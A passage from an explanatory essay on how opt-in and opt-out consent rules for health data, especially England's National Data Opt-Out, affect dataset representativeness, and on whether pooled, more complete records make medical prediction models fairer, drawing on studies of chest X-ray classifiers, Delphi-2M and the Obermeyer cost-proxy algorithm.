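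If a hospital has the staff time to ask each patient, an opt-in may therefore lose few people. Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, has since moved from opt-out to opt-in, and *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (2024) concludes that the change is achievable in practice. About 85 percent of Radboudumc's patients use its online portal, a much higher share than at other Dutch hospitals, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The evaluators still considered response bias a concern.

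The review concludes that people who opt in are more likely to be male, better educated, richer and healthier, but the evidence for these differences is uneven. The finding about men comes from one study of British patients with anaemia, while three other studies found no difference between the sexes. Both studies that examined education found that better-educated people agreed more often, but one of them, on young people in Dutch secure care, had no education data for 47 percent of those who refused. Studies disagreed on whether older or younger people were more likely to agree.

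The most worrying result comes from a New Zealand breast cancer register, where the cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13 percent of the patients who did not consent and only 3 percent of those who did. A model trained only on the consenting patients would learn from a healthier group. But the register did not distinguish women who refused from women whom nobody asked, and doctors may well hesitate to bring up research with seriously ill patients. Some of the apparent consent bias may therefore come from whom the staff chose to ask.

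The review's main weakness is that only two of its 15 studies used an opt-out, so they provide little evidence about who refuses. The second took place in Minnesota, where state law treated silence as permission. Of 2,463 patients, 3.2 percent refused even after three reminders, and refusal was more common among people aged 60 or over. Neither opt-out study reported on ethnicity. Most of the 15 studies drew on hospital records, often of people with one disease, who probably care more than others about research on it. In both opt-out studies the researchers wrote to everyone, whereas a national opt-out often depends on people hearing about it from the news.

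Still, the default probably makes some difference. National electronic patient records, which doctors use for care, provide a rough comparison. *Citizen Views on an Opt-Out Approach to National Electronic Health Records* reports that nearly 97 percent of Austrians are enrolled under an opt-out. Under opt-in, the figure was 10 percent in France, and in 2023 it was below 1 percent in both Germany and Switzerland. These countries differ in many other ways, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

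### Who opted out in England before 2021

*The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) examined the type 2 opt-out, a national opt-out in England that the National Data Opt-Out replaced in 2018. In December 2017, about 1.4 million people had a type 2 opt-out, or 2.39 percent of registered patients.

NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national databases, had already worked out the rates for different groups in hospital outpatient records from 2015–16.

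| Group of outpatients | Opted out |
|---|---|
| Black | 4.61 percent |
| White | 2.87 percent |
| Asian | 1.91 percent |
| Women | 3.03 percent |
| Men | 2.68 percent |
| In their twenties | 2.48 percent |
| In their sixties | 3.67 percent |
| In their seventies | 3.81 percent |

Black patients opted out 1.6 times as often as white patients. To illustrate how this affects a dataset, suppose there are a million outpatients, of whom 40,000 (4 percent) are Black and, for simplicity, the rest are white.

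| | Before opt-outs | Opt out | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 40,000 | 1,844 | 38,156 |
| White patients | 960,000 | 27,552 | 932,448 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,396 | 970,604 |

Black patients now make up 38,156 of the 970,604 people in the dataset, or 3.93 percent. If they had opted out at the white rate, 1,148 would have left instead of 1,844, and the dataset would have about 700 more Black patients. The share barely changes because most people in both groups stay, 95.4 percent of Black patients and 97.1 percent of white patients. Even if both opt-out rates rose fivefold, to about 23 and 14 percent, the Black share would fall only to 3.6 percent.

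Opt-out rates in some places are much higher than the national average. Piel and colleagues report outpatient opt-out rates from 0.61 percent in one part of West Yorkshire to 11.51 percent in one part of Greater Manchester. In December 2017, 188 of 6,854 GP practices had rates above 10 percent, and 24 had rates above 50 percent. A few reported more opt-outs than patients, which NHS Digital attributed to people who had died, had left the practice or were registered for a different service.

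Piel and colleagues doubt that over 90 percent of the patients at a practice with thousands of people individually asked to opt out. *National data opt out programme*, a paper on maternity statistics, reports that every patient at some practices had an opt-out by December 2018, and it raises the same doubt. If practices opted patients out on their behalf, some of the people missing from English data never made a choice.

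The campaigners at medConfidential reject that explanation. Their *Opt out rates over time* (November 2025) says that in 2018 the health service wrote to people who had a type 2 opt-out to tell them it had become a national opt-out. The group argues that if practices had opted out large numbers of patients without asking, many would have reversed the choice, but the total kept rising. This is weak evidence, because most people do nothing when they receive a letter about a default, as the Australian trial found, and patients whose practices had opted them out might also have done nothing.

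Whatever the cause, such practices matter a great deal for local research. Piel and colleagues' unit studies health near hazards such as incinerators and airports. Before the opt-outs, it found higher risks of stroke and heart disease in noisy neighbourhoods near Heathrow, which also had larger non-white populations. If many patients at the practices closest to an airport have opted out, and they differ from those who remain, a similar study could miss a real danger or report a false one, even if it included data from the rest of England.

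### The rise in 2021

In May 2021 the government announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a central, pseudonymised database of GP records. Campaigners urged people to opt out before the 23 June deadline. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that opt-outs rose by 1,339,862 between the end of May and the end of June, raising the rate from 2.77 to 4.97 percent.

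The rise also changed which age groups opted out most. In May, people in their seventies had the highest rate, at 4.04 percent. By the end of June, people in their thirties had the highest, at 6.37 percent, and the rate for people in their forties had more than doubled, from 2.89 to 6.04 percent. The rate for children under ten hardly changed. Women remained more likely to opt out than men, at 5.53 percent compared with 4.41 percent. The rate more than tripled in Leicester but rose by about a seventh in Blackpool.

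Who opts out seems to depend on which controversy people hear about, so a researcher who compares records extracted before and after the summer of 2021 will be looking at slightly different populations. Opt-outs had little effect on the share of people in their forties, who made up 13.1 percent of registered patients in June 2021 and 13.0 percent of those who had not opted out.

The two papers differ on whether opt-out rates vary with deprivation. Piel and colleagues found significantly lower rates in the most deprived areas. Tazare and colleagues plotted the rates at 6,570 practices against an official index of deprivation and saw wide variation but no clear trend. The difference in methods may partly explain the disagreement, since a formal test on thousands of practices will detect a difference too small to see on a chart. The 2021 campaign may also have changed the pattern. Both teams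 ranked practices by the deprivation of the surrounding area, which is only a rough guide to how poor their patients are.

Neither paper gives evidence that opt-outs disproportionately remove poor people. Opt-in rules may well do so, since the British anaemia study found that patients in deprived areas were less likely to agree.

The opt-out rate settled at its new level after 2021. It stood at 5.62 percent on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a regular survey of public attitudes.

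| Date | Opt-out rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 (type 2) | 2.17 percent | Piel and colleagues |
| December 2017 (type 2) | 2.39 percent | Piel and colleagues |
| December 2018 | 2.8 percent | *National data opt out programme* |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77 percent | Tazare and colleagues |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97 percent | Tazare and colleagues |
| November 2021 | 5.39 percent | Tazare and colleagues |
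| January 2024 | 5.40 percent | Tazare and colleagues |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.62 percent | Understanding Patient Data |

The type 1 opt-out, which covers only GP records, is less common. medConfidential puts it at 3.3 percent in March 2025, or about two million people, and says that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of them. That would mean an average of more than 22,000 opt-outs at each of these practices, over twice the number of patients at an average English practice. Either these practices are very large and nearly all their patients have opted out, or the count is wrong.

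The national rate may be rising again. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a letter of 21 August in which the minister James Frith told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. He attributed the increase, about 0.1 percent of the population, to media interest, and said he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir, the American company associated with the Federated Data Platform. The health service does not apply the opt-out to that platform, so patients who opt out in protest leave research datasets while their records stay on the platform.

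Frith also wrote in his letter that the opt-out rate was below 1 percent before it rose in 2021. It was 2.77 percent according to the health service's own statistics, which Tazare and colleagues used, so the rise that year was smaller than he suggested.

Opt-out rates could rise much further if people learned how the default works and acted on their views. In the May 2026 survey, 27 percent of respondents thought they had opted out, nearly five times the true rate, and another 36 percent did not know they could. Younger people, Londoners and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they had opted out. Women were less likely to say so than men, although official figures show that women opt out more, so these answers are a poor guide to who has opted out. People may be as confused in Germany, where 8.9 percent of those surveyed for *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out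 Mechanism* (2025) said they had an electronic patient record, against 1 percent in official statistics. In that survey, 22.6 percent opposed sharing data from the records for research.

### When opt-outs distort a finding

Even if opt-outs hardly change a dataset's mix of ages or ethnic groups, they could still distort what researchers learn from it. Many studies of pooled records test whether people with one condition are more likely to have another. Tazare and colleagues use an invented case of ten million people, of whom 10 percent have anxiety and 1 percent have a rare cancer, with no link between the two. People fall into four groups according to which of the conditions they have, and each group loses some members to opt-outs. Let *s* followed by two digits be the share of a group that stays in the data. The first digit is 1 if the group's members have anxiety and 0 if they don't, and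 the second digit shows the same for the cancer.

| Group | People | Share that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and cancer | 10,000 | s11 |
| Anxiety only | 990,000 | s10 |
| Cancer only | 90,000 | s01 |
| Neither | 8,910,000 | s00 |

The odds ratio is a standard measure of whether two conditions go together. A value of 1 means that they are unrelated, and a value above 1 means that people with one are more likely to have the other. With everyone in the data,

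odds ratio = (10,000 × 8,910,000) / (990,000 × 90,000) = 1.

After the opt-outs, each number shrinks to its own share, so the researcher calculates

observed odds ratio = (s11 × 10,000 × s00 × 8,910,000) / (s10 × 990,000 × s01 × 90,000).

Taking the shares out of the fraction gives a rule that holds whatever the numbers in the groups:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01).

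The opt-outs distort the association only if the last fraction differs from 1. The opt-out rates in these examples are invented.

| Who opts out | s11 | s10 | s01 | s00 | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 percent of people with anxiety, 5 percent of others | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 percent of people with either condition or both, 5 percent of others | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
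| 20 percent of people with both conditions, 10 percent with one, 5 percent with neither | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

If only anxiety affects the decision to opt out, the distortion cancels, because anxious people leave at the same rate whether or not they have the cancer. Tazare and colleagues found the same in their simulation, where the estimate stayed correct but became less precise. They also warn that a link between opting out and either condition may produce a false association, but under the formula this can happen only if both conditions affect the decision. Even then, the estimate isn't distorted if each condition reduces the share of people who stay by the same proportion whether or not they have the other.

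With ten million people, even a 6 percent distortion would look like a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 1.06 would run from about 1.03 to 1.08, so a researcher who didn't know about the opt-outs would conclude that anxiety and this cancer were connected. More records would narrow the interval without correcting the distortion.

The formula also limits how much opt-outs can distort an association. If no group loses more than 10 percent of its members, the fraction must lie between 0.81 and 1.23. Opt-outs on that scale could create or hide a weak association, but they could not make the odds appear to double when there is no effect. The limits would be much wider if one group lost half its members, as at some of the practices that Piel and colleagues describe. Because the limits depend on the highest opt-out rate in any of the four groups, a low national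 rate does not guarantee a small distortion. People with a stigmatised illness might opt out far more often than others, but the published figures do not show whether they do.

Opt-outs distort simple frequencies more easily than associations. If a cancer affects 1 percent of the population, and 10 percent of people with it opt out compared with 5 percent of everyone else, it will appear to affect 0.95 percent of people in the remaining data. A prediction model trained on that data would learn the lower frequency, so its forecasts for this cancer would be about 5 percent too low.

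Having fewer people in the data matters less. Tazare and colleagues consider a hypothetical study of ten million adults, designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With complete data, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78 percent if 5 percent of people opt out at random, and to 71 percent if 20 percent do. Losing records matters more in studies of small groups. Early in the pandemic, so few children had died of Covid-19 that researchers struggled to estimate how much a learning disability increased a child's risk, and fewer records would have made this harder.

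### Whether anyone has shown an effect

medConfidential maintains that the best evidence shows no material effect from opt-outs. It says that researchers who predict irrecoverable damage always argue from hypothetical cases, as Tazare and colleagues do, and that projects which look for damage and find none rarely publish the result. It gives several examples. England's cancer registry insisted that the national opt-out would ruin its data, and it has not. The health service collected GP records for pandemic research without the people who had type 1 opt-outs, and researchers would surely have publicised any harm. NHS England itself, which used related data to help decide who should get Covid boosters, argues that those opt-outs had no effect. The group also cites the official figures on deprivation, which it calls broadly flat.

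medConfidential is probably right that a few percent more data would rarely rescue a failed project. The drop in the chance of detection from 80 to 78 percent supports this. Its case on bias is weaker, because a study distorted by opt-outs looks like any other study. Tazare and colleagues point out that once people opt out, researchers cannot use their data, even to find out how they differ from everyone else. Researchers therefore cannot measure the distortion or correct for it.

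The public figures don't show whether people with a particular illness opt out unusually often. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* breaks the rate down by age, gender, area and deprivation, but not by ethnicity or diagnosis. A separate extract combines age with gender. We can infer little about the four groups in the formula from flat figures on deprivation.

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a British database of de-identified GP records, leaves out people who have opted out. Tazare and colleagues cite studies showing that, up to May 2021, its patients were still broadly representative of the population by age, sex, ethnicity and the deprivation of their area. The opt-out rate nearly doubled soon after. Mourby (2025), a legal scholar, adds in *The 'DPIA+'* that the finding covers only one database. A national store of Covid-19 data, which the government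 built to help allocate resources, drew on 35 sources that may have been less representative. Mourby calls opt-outs a constant source of potential bias and thinks officials who rely on such data should be told about the gaps before they act on it.

Neither side has evidence that would settle the matter. Outside researchers can't see the records of people who opted out, but the health service still holds them for care. NHS Digital compared outpatients who had opted out with those who had not, which gave Piel and colleagues the rates by ethnicity. Tazare and colleagues could not repeat that analysis because the data were not available. If the health service published opt-out rates for people with particular diagnoses, as totals that identify nobody, researchers could use real rates in the formula and test medConfidential's claim.

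### Larger gaps

Other causes remove far more people from health datasets than opt-outs do. Ahmed's *Medical Records*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in April 2026, reported that 2,428 of the United Kingdom's 7,660 GP practices (32 percent) had asked to contribute to CPRD. The share was 35 percent in England, 25 percent in Scotland, 10 percent in Wales and 8 percent in Northern Ireland. CPRD's licence and fees support coverage of at most 35 percent of the population, and technical problems prevent it from using data from 402 English practices that have signed up. If the 2,428 include those 402, only about 26 percent of UK practices supply usable data.

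Either type of opt-out stops new data about a patient from reaching CPRD. If patients opted out at the English national rate, then of 100 patients spread evenly across British practices, 68 would be missing because their practice does not contribute and about two because they had opted out.

Practices that stay out of CPRD can leave a larger gap in the data than individual opt-outs but distort results less. CPRD aims for a representative sample of practices and patients, and when a practice stays out, its anxious and healthy patients are both missing. All four groups in the formula then shrink in about the same proportion, so the fraction stays close to 1. Researchers also know which practices are missing and can compensate, for example by giving more weight to the few Welsh practices that take part. Individuals opt out for reasons that may relate to their health, and researchers have little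 information to correct for their absence.

| Why records are missing | Share missing | What researchers can find out about the missing people |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Opt-Out, England, May 2026 | 5.6 percent of patients | Age, sex, area and deprivation, but not ethnicity or diagnosis |
| GP practice does not contribute to CPRD, UK, April 2026 | 68 percent of practices | Where the practices are, and how CPRD's patients compare with the population |
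| Mother did not reply to the opt-in letter, South Australia | 79 percent of mothers | Age, education and income |
| Comet's developers filtered the patient out of Cosmos | About 61 percent of patients | Anything in the records |

The developers' filters removed many more people than opt-outs do in England, but the developers can include those people by changing a setting and rerunning the training.

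Health data can include people with a condition without identifying them as having it. Mourby cites an estimate that only 23 percent of people with learning disabilities are on the national learning disability register, and later studies linked learning disability to a higher risk of death from Covid-19. The other 77 percent may have full medical records and may never have opted out, but a researcher who relied on the register would count them as people without a learning disability and so understate the difference between the two groups.

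## Whether more complete data makes models fairer

The gaps in England's learning disability register suggest that a model can misjudge people even when their records are in its training data. Pooling data by default can make models fairer by including more people from disadvantaged groups, but missing people are only one reason a model may work worse for a group. Doctors may also have recorded the group's illnesses badly, or the developer may have chosen a training target that is a poor substitute for health. Extra records do not by themselves supply a diagnosis nobody made or correct a badly chosen target.

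### People missing from the data

A dataset can lack whole groups because of where researchers collect it. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) reports that most participants in a Spanish research project on diseases of old age lived in towns because the hospitals running the studies were there. One of the studies took its data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be better off.

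Researchers test whether such gaps harm a model by varying the make-up of the training data and measuring the errors for each group. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained models to recognise 14 diseases on images of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent were of women. Each training set had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's images contained the same number of cases of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor the amount of illness could explain a difference in the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

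The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. When women made up 25 percent of the training set, the average result for women was still significantly worse than with a balanced set. But models trained on about 24,000 images of each sex did as well on women, within measurable limits, as models trained on about 48,000 images of women alone.

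Later studies have found that the effect of a group's share of the training data on accuracy for that group varies from case to case. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, cite work by Weng and colleagues and by Čevora and colleagues in which accuracy on medical images of women stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training data rose. They also fine-tuned models on 11 datasets of equal size, raising a group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. A chest X-ray model did as well on older patients when it was fine-tuned on none of them as when it was fine-tuned only on them. A model for skin images was almost 10 percent less accurate on pictures from one source if it had not been fine-tuned on any from that source.

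A difference in design may explain part of the disagreement. Alloula and colleagues first trained each model on a random sample of the same data, which included some members of the group they later withheld. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a model trained only on general photographs. A model is better prepared for a group left out of only the last stage of training than for one left out of all of it.

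Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups gain from a larger share of the training data: they were rare in the earlier training data, the model initially did badly on them, or they had an unusual number of positive cases. None of these consistently predicted the results. They instead propose that the gain depends on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image before making a decision. If patients with the same diagnosis get similar numbers whichever group they belong to, a rule learned from one group will work for the other. They prove a limited version of this for models in which developers retrain only the last layer. The benefit of adding a missing group's data therefore depends on whether the model represents a disease differently in that group, which developers cannot determine by counting patients.

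These experiments used images and text. Pooled health records add another difficulty, because a hospital's records of minority patients also reflect its own habits of testing, treating and coding. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added another 1,000 patients to the training data, either from a different hospital or, for comparison, from the same one.

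At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for both white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity the researchers grouped as "Other". At a second hospital, adding data improved accuracy overall and for white patients, but sometimes significantly reduced it for Black patients and the "Other" group, even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

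A developer who wants to help a particular group might choose the hospital with the highest proportion of such patients, the one with the most of them, or the one whose patients most resemble the people on whom the model will be used. Tan and colleagues tried all three approaches, and none reliably predicted an improvement. Developers will be able to use the European quality label to see which population a dataset covers but, on this evidence, not to decide which hospital's data to add.

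Their test sets were small, so some of the results are noisy. In a group that makes up 5 percent of 400 patients, or 20 people, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points. They averaged over five rounds of testing, which reduces the noise but does not remove it.

They did find one measure that went with low accuracy in every group, which they call mean discrepancy. It is the gap between the share of a group for whom the model predicts an outcome and the share who have it. The connection is partly arithmetic:

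accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

Adding records from a hospital with sicker patients can make a model predict too many deaths. If 10 percent of a group die in hospital and the model predicts death for 25 percent, at least 15 percent of its predictions for that group are wrong. Developers can reduce such errors after training through calibration, which adjusts the model's scores so that, for example, about 10 percent of patients given a 10 percent risk have the outcome. Tan and colleagues got the best results for groups by combining added data with calibration. Calibration needs outcome records from the place where doctors will use the model, so pooled records from elsewhere cannot replace it.

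### Volunteers and whole populations

The clearest comparison between volunteers and a whole population comes from Delphi-2M, a model of disease histories that Shmatko and colleagues trained on 402,799 UK Biobank participants. These volunteers are more often white than the British population as a whole, and on average they are richer, better educated and healthier. The team then tested the model, without retraining it, on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark. Danish registers cover the entire population and link each person's records through a personal identification number, so the test included everyone aged 50 to 80 who was living in Denmark at the start of 2016.

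The model's average AUC across hundreds of diseases was 0.69 for UK Biobank and 0.67 for Denmark. It also tended to do well on the same diseases in both countries. Much of what it learned from volunteers therefore held for people who had not volunteered. The small drop may come from missing data rather than from volunteering, because the Danish dataset lacked the smoking, alcohol and body mass details that the model normally uses.

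The AUC measures only ranking, however. If a model estimated everyone's risk at half its true value, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same. But a clinic that used those estimates to treat everyone above a 10 percent risk would miss people whose true risk was 15 percent. Volunteer data can easily produce errors of this kind. UK Biobank recruited people in middle age, so its records contain no deaths before recruitment. Shmatko and colleagues show that this distorts the model's estimates of mortality, and indirectly its estimates of cancers and other diseases that often kill.

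A Danish average is also weak evidence about the British groups that UK Biobank underrepresents. The model reproduced the pattern in its training data, where white participants had lower rates of disease and people in deprived areas had higher rates. This shows that it learned the differences between the volunteers, who may not be typical of their own groups. The main article gives no accuracy figures by ethnicity or deprivation. A supplementary table lists diseases for which the model may favour some groups, based on a test of whether the AUC differs between groups by more than chance.

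That test leaves out any combination of age band and sex with fewer than six cases of a disease, because statistics based on so few cases are unreliable. Suppose a minority makes up 2 percent of the 100,639 people held out for testing, or about 2,000 people. A disease that affects one person in 1,000 would give about two cases in that group, which is too few to test. A national pool with a hundred times as many people would have about 200. More records from a small group can show whether a model fails that group, even where they do not improve the model.

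Denmark's registers also have gaps. The diagnoses in this test came from hospitals, so a Danish woman treated for diabetes only by her family doctor would appear in the data as not having it. UK Biobank has GP records for some participants and asked every participant about their illnesses. The Danish data cover a larger share of the population but may miss illnesses that the British data would include.

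### Illness that the records miss

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have the same disease equally often, but doctors find it less often in one of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 1,000 (10 percent) | 1,000 (10 percent) |
| Share of them whom doctors diagnose | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| People with a diagnosis on record | 800 | 500 |
| Risk the model learns | 8 percent | 5 percent |

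If nobody receives a false diagnosis, the rule is

learned risk = true risk × share diagnosed.

The rule does not depend on the number of people. With 10,000 people in group B, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 5 percent would run from about 4.6 to 5.4 percent. With a million, it would run from 4.96 to 5.04 percent, giving the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number. An ordinary test would not reveal the mistake, because the test patients come from the same records. The model predicts 5 percent for group B, and 5 percent of the test patients in that group have a diagnosis, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

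The error can then grow. If a clinic offers a check-up to everyone with a predicted risk above 6 percent, it will invite all of group A and nobody from group B. Suppose doctors use the check-ups to find half of the 200 cases they had missed in group A. The next model will predict a risk of 9 percent for group A and still 5 percent for group B, although the disease is equally common in both.

Removing group membership from the inputs would not solve this. If nothing else in the record revealed a person's group, the model would give everyone a risk of 6.5 percent, which is too low for both groups.

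A developer who knew what share of each group's cases had been diagnosed could divide the recorded rates by those shares and recover the true rate of 10 percent. The records do not contain those shares, so someone would have to test a random sample of group B, whether or not they had ever reported symptoms. If 200 of 2,000 people had the disease and only 100 of them had a diagnosis on record, the share would be 50 percent. Those 2,000 tests would correct the model more than another million ordinary records would.

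Other types of records can also help. Suppose that 200 of the 500 people in group B without a diagnosis in the hospital data have one recorded at small practices, which the European regulation exempts. If a country removed the exemption, the risk the model learns for group B would rise to 7 percent. Laboratory results might reveal a few more cases, such as patients with high blood sugar whose doctors never entered a diagnosis. Nobody has diagnosed or tested the rest, so no pool of records will show their illness.

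Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned this kind of gap. The model predicted diseases that appear only in hospital records about ten times as often for people who already had other hospital records. Its predicted rate of septicaemia, a severe blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93 percent of cases, was eight times as high for people with any other hospital data. Some of the difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker. But some participants lacked data from some sources, and the team concluded that some of the associations only reflect how UK Biobank assembled its data.

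A model's inputs can also reflect how often a person sees a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study in which sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening all helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of healthcare. A model that relies on them will probably do worse for people who rarely see a doctor, such as Ana in a year when she cannot get time off work.

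Some forms leave out the category a participant belongs in. Occupation matters in studies of hearing loss because factory noise damages hearing, but one such study in the Spanish project used a standard list of occupations that did not include homemakers. After the researchers added the category, 35 percent of the women and none of the men fell into it. Recruiting more women would not have corrected the list.

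Accurate records can also preserve unequal treatment. Arias-Duart and colleagues cite research showing that women in pain received less effective relief than men, with fewer opioids and more antidepressants. A model like Comet, which learns to predict the next prescription, would learn that pattern no matter how many women's records it was trained on.

### When cost stands in for health

In a well-known case of a badly chosen training target, the records were largely accurate and included Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients scoring in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for consideration, and the software prompted doctors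 to consider extra care for anyone above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its makers, like much of the industry, assumed that the patients who would cost the most were those who most needed help.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to the patients' health records. The algorithm's scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

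The score underestimated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than white patients with the same score. A Black patient's care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost had to underestimate Black patients' needs. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs, childcare, distrust and discrimination by doctors.

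To measure the effect on who qualified, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This widely quoted figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, information no model has in advance.

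In a separate experiment, researchers trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target each one predicted. They then looked at the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

| Training target | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs that the top 3 percent account for | Share of all active chronic conditions that they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
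| Total cost | 14.1 percent | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0 percent | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7 percent | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged, without adding any records. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a health system that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the cost model. The choice between them depends on what the programme is for, so an accuracy score cannot settle it.

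Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the health system had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the most predicted illness in each band.

The number of chronic conditions is not a perfect target either, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses, as in group B, the model trained on chronic conditions still underestimated their needs. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results are a useful check because they do not depend on a diagnosis, although patients still have to be tested.

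When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, it found the same bias even with 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost, using the same patients and inputs. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

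### Later work on the same problem

Developers may not have a better target to switch to. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that giving a model fewer inputs can help in that case. They used a synthetic copy of the data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in that form to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex, race and current health, and the other used only the 128 on current health.

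The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past spending helps predict future spending, but when two patients are equally ill, the one who spent more last year may have had easier access to doctors. Including past spending therefore makes the forecast a worse guide to need. The smaller model left out both past costs and demographic details, so the comparison does not show how much each omission contributed.

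Their general rule uses four quantities: the true outcome Y, such as illness; the substitute Y′ that the model predicts, such as cost; the inputs X already in the model; and a further input Z. Cov(Y, Z | X) measures whether Y and Z rise together among patients with the same X. On average across patients, a developer should leave Z out if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs, or Cov(Y, Z | X) = 0.

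In those cases the model without Z has a smaller average squared error on the true outcome, provided the fuller model's forecast is linear in Z. But developers who lack data on Y have to assume how it relates to Z. If the substitute differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps, as most developers expect.

A developer applying for European data might reasonably ask for insurance claims and reimbursements along with health records. If the model is trained to predict costs, the extra data could make its predictions more accurate but the model less useful to patients. The rule that applicants may get only the data they need could then help fairness as well as privacy.

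Models are still often trained to predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* studied patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and checked its cost model by comparing predicted with actual costs for each ethnic group. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed that check. The comparison is useful for planning a state's budget, but it cannot show whether the model would find the people who most need care.

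Finding a bad prediction target does not take a large data pool. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applies a statistical test called AEquity to the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and making up 3 percent of the available data, is enough to identify the least biased target.

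### What a pooling law can change

A pooling law most directly changes who is missing from the data. Larrazabal and colleagues found that models were less accurate for women when women made up a quarter of the images. The South Australian trial suggests that opt-in can create an imbalance of that size between more and less educated people. Opt-outs at English rates change a group's share by a fraction of a percentage point, far less than the smallest step in any of these experiments. The fairness argument is therefore a fairly good reason to prefer an opt-out to a poorly run opt-in, but a weak reason to abolish the opt-out.

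The law can correct poor records only where the missing information exists elsewhere. An access body can link Ana's hospital record to her laboratory results, and a country can include small practices, but neither step adds diagnoses for people no doctor has examined. Health surveys might show how many such people there are, but they join the European system only in 2031, and only if researchers have carried them out.

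The European regulation leaves the choice of training target almost entirely to the developer, and the checks on a permit application do not cover whether that target is a good measure of health. The EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, but even a perfectly representative dataset would not have changed Obermeyer and colleagues' result.

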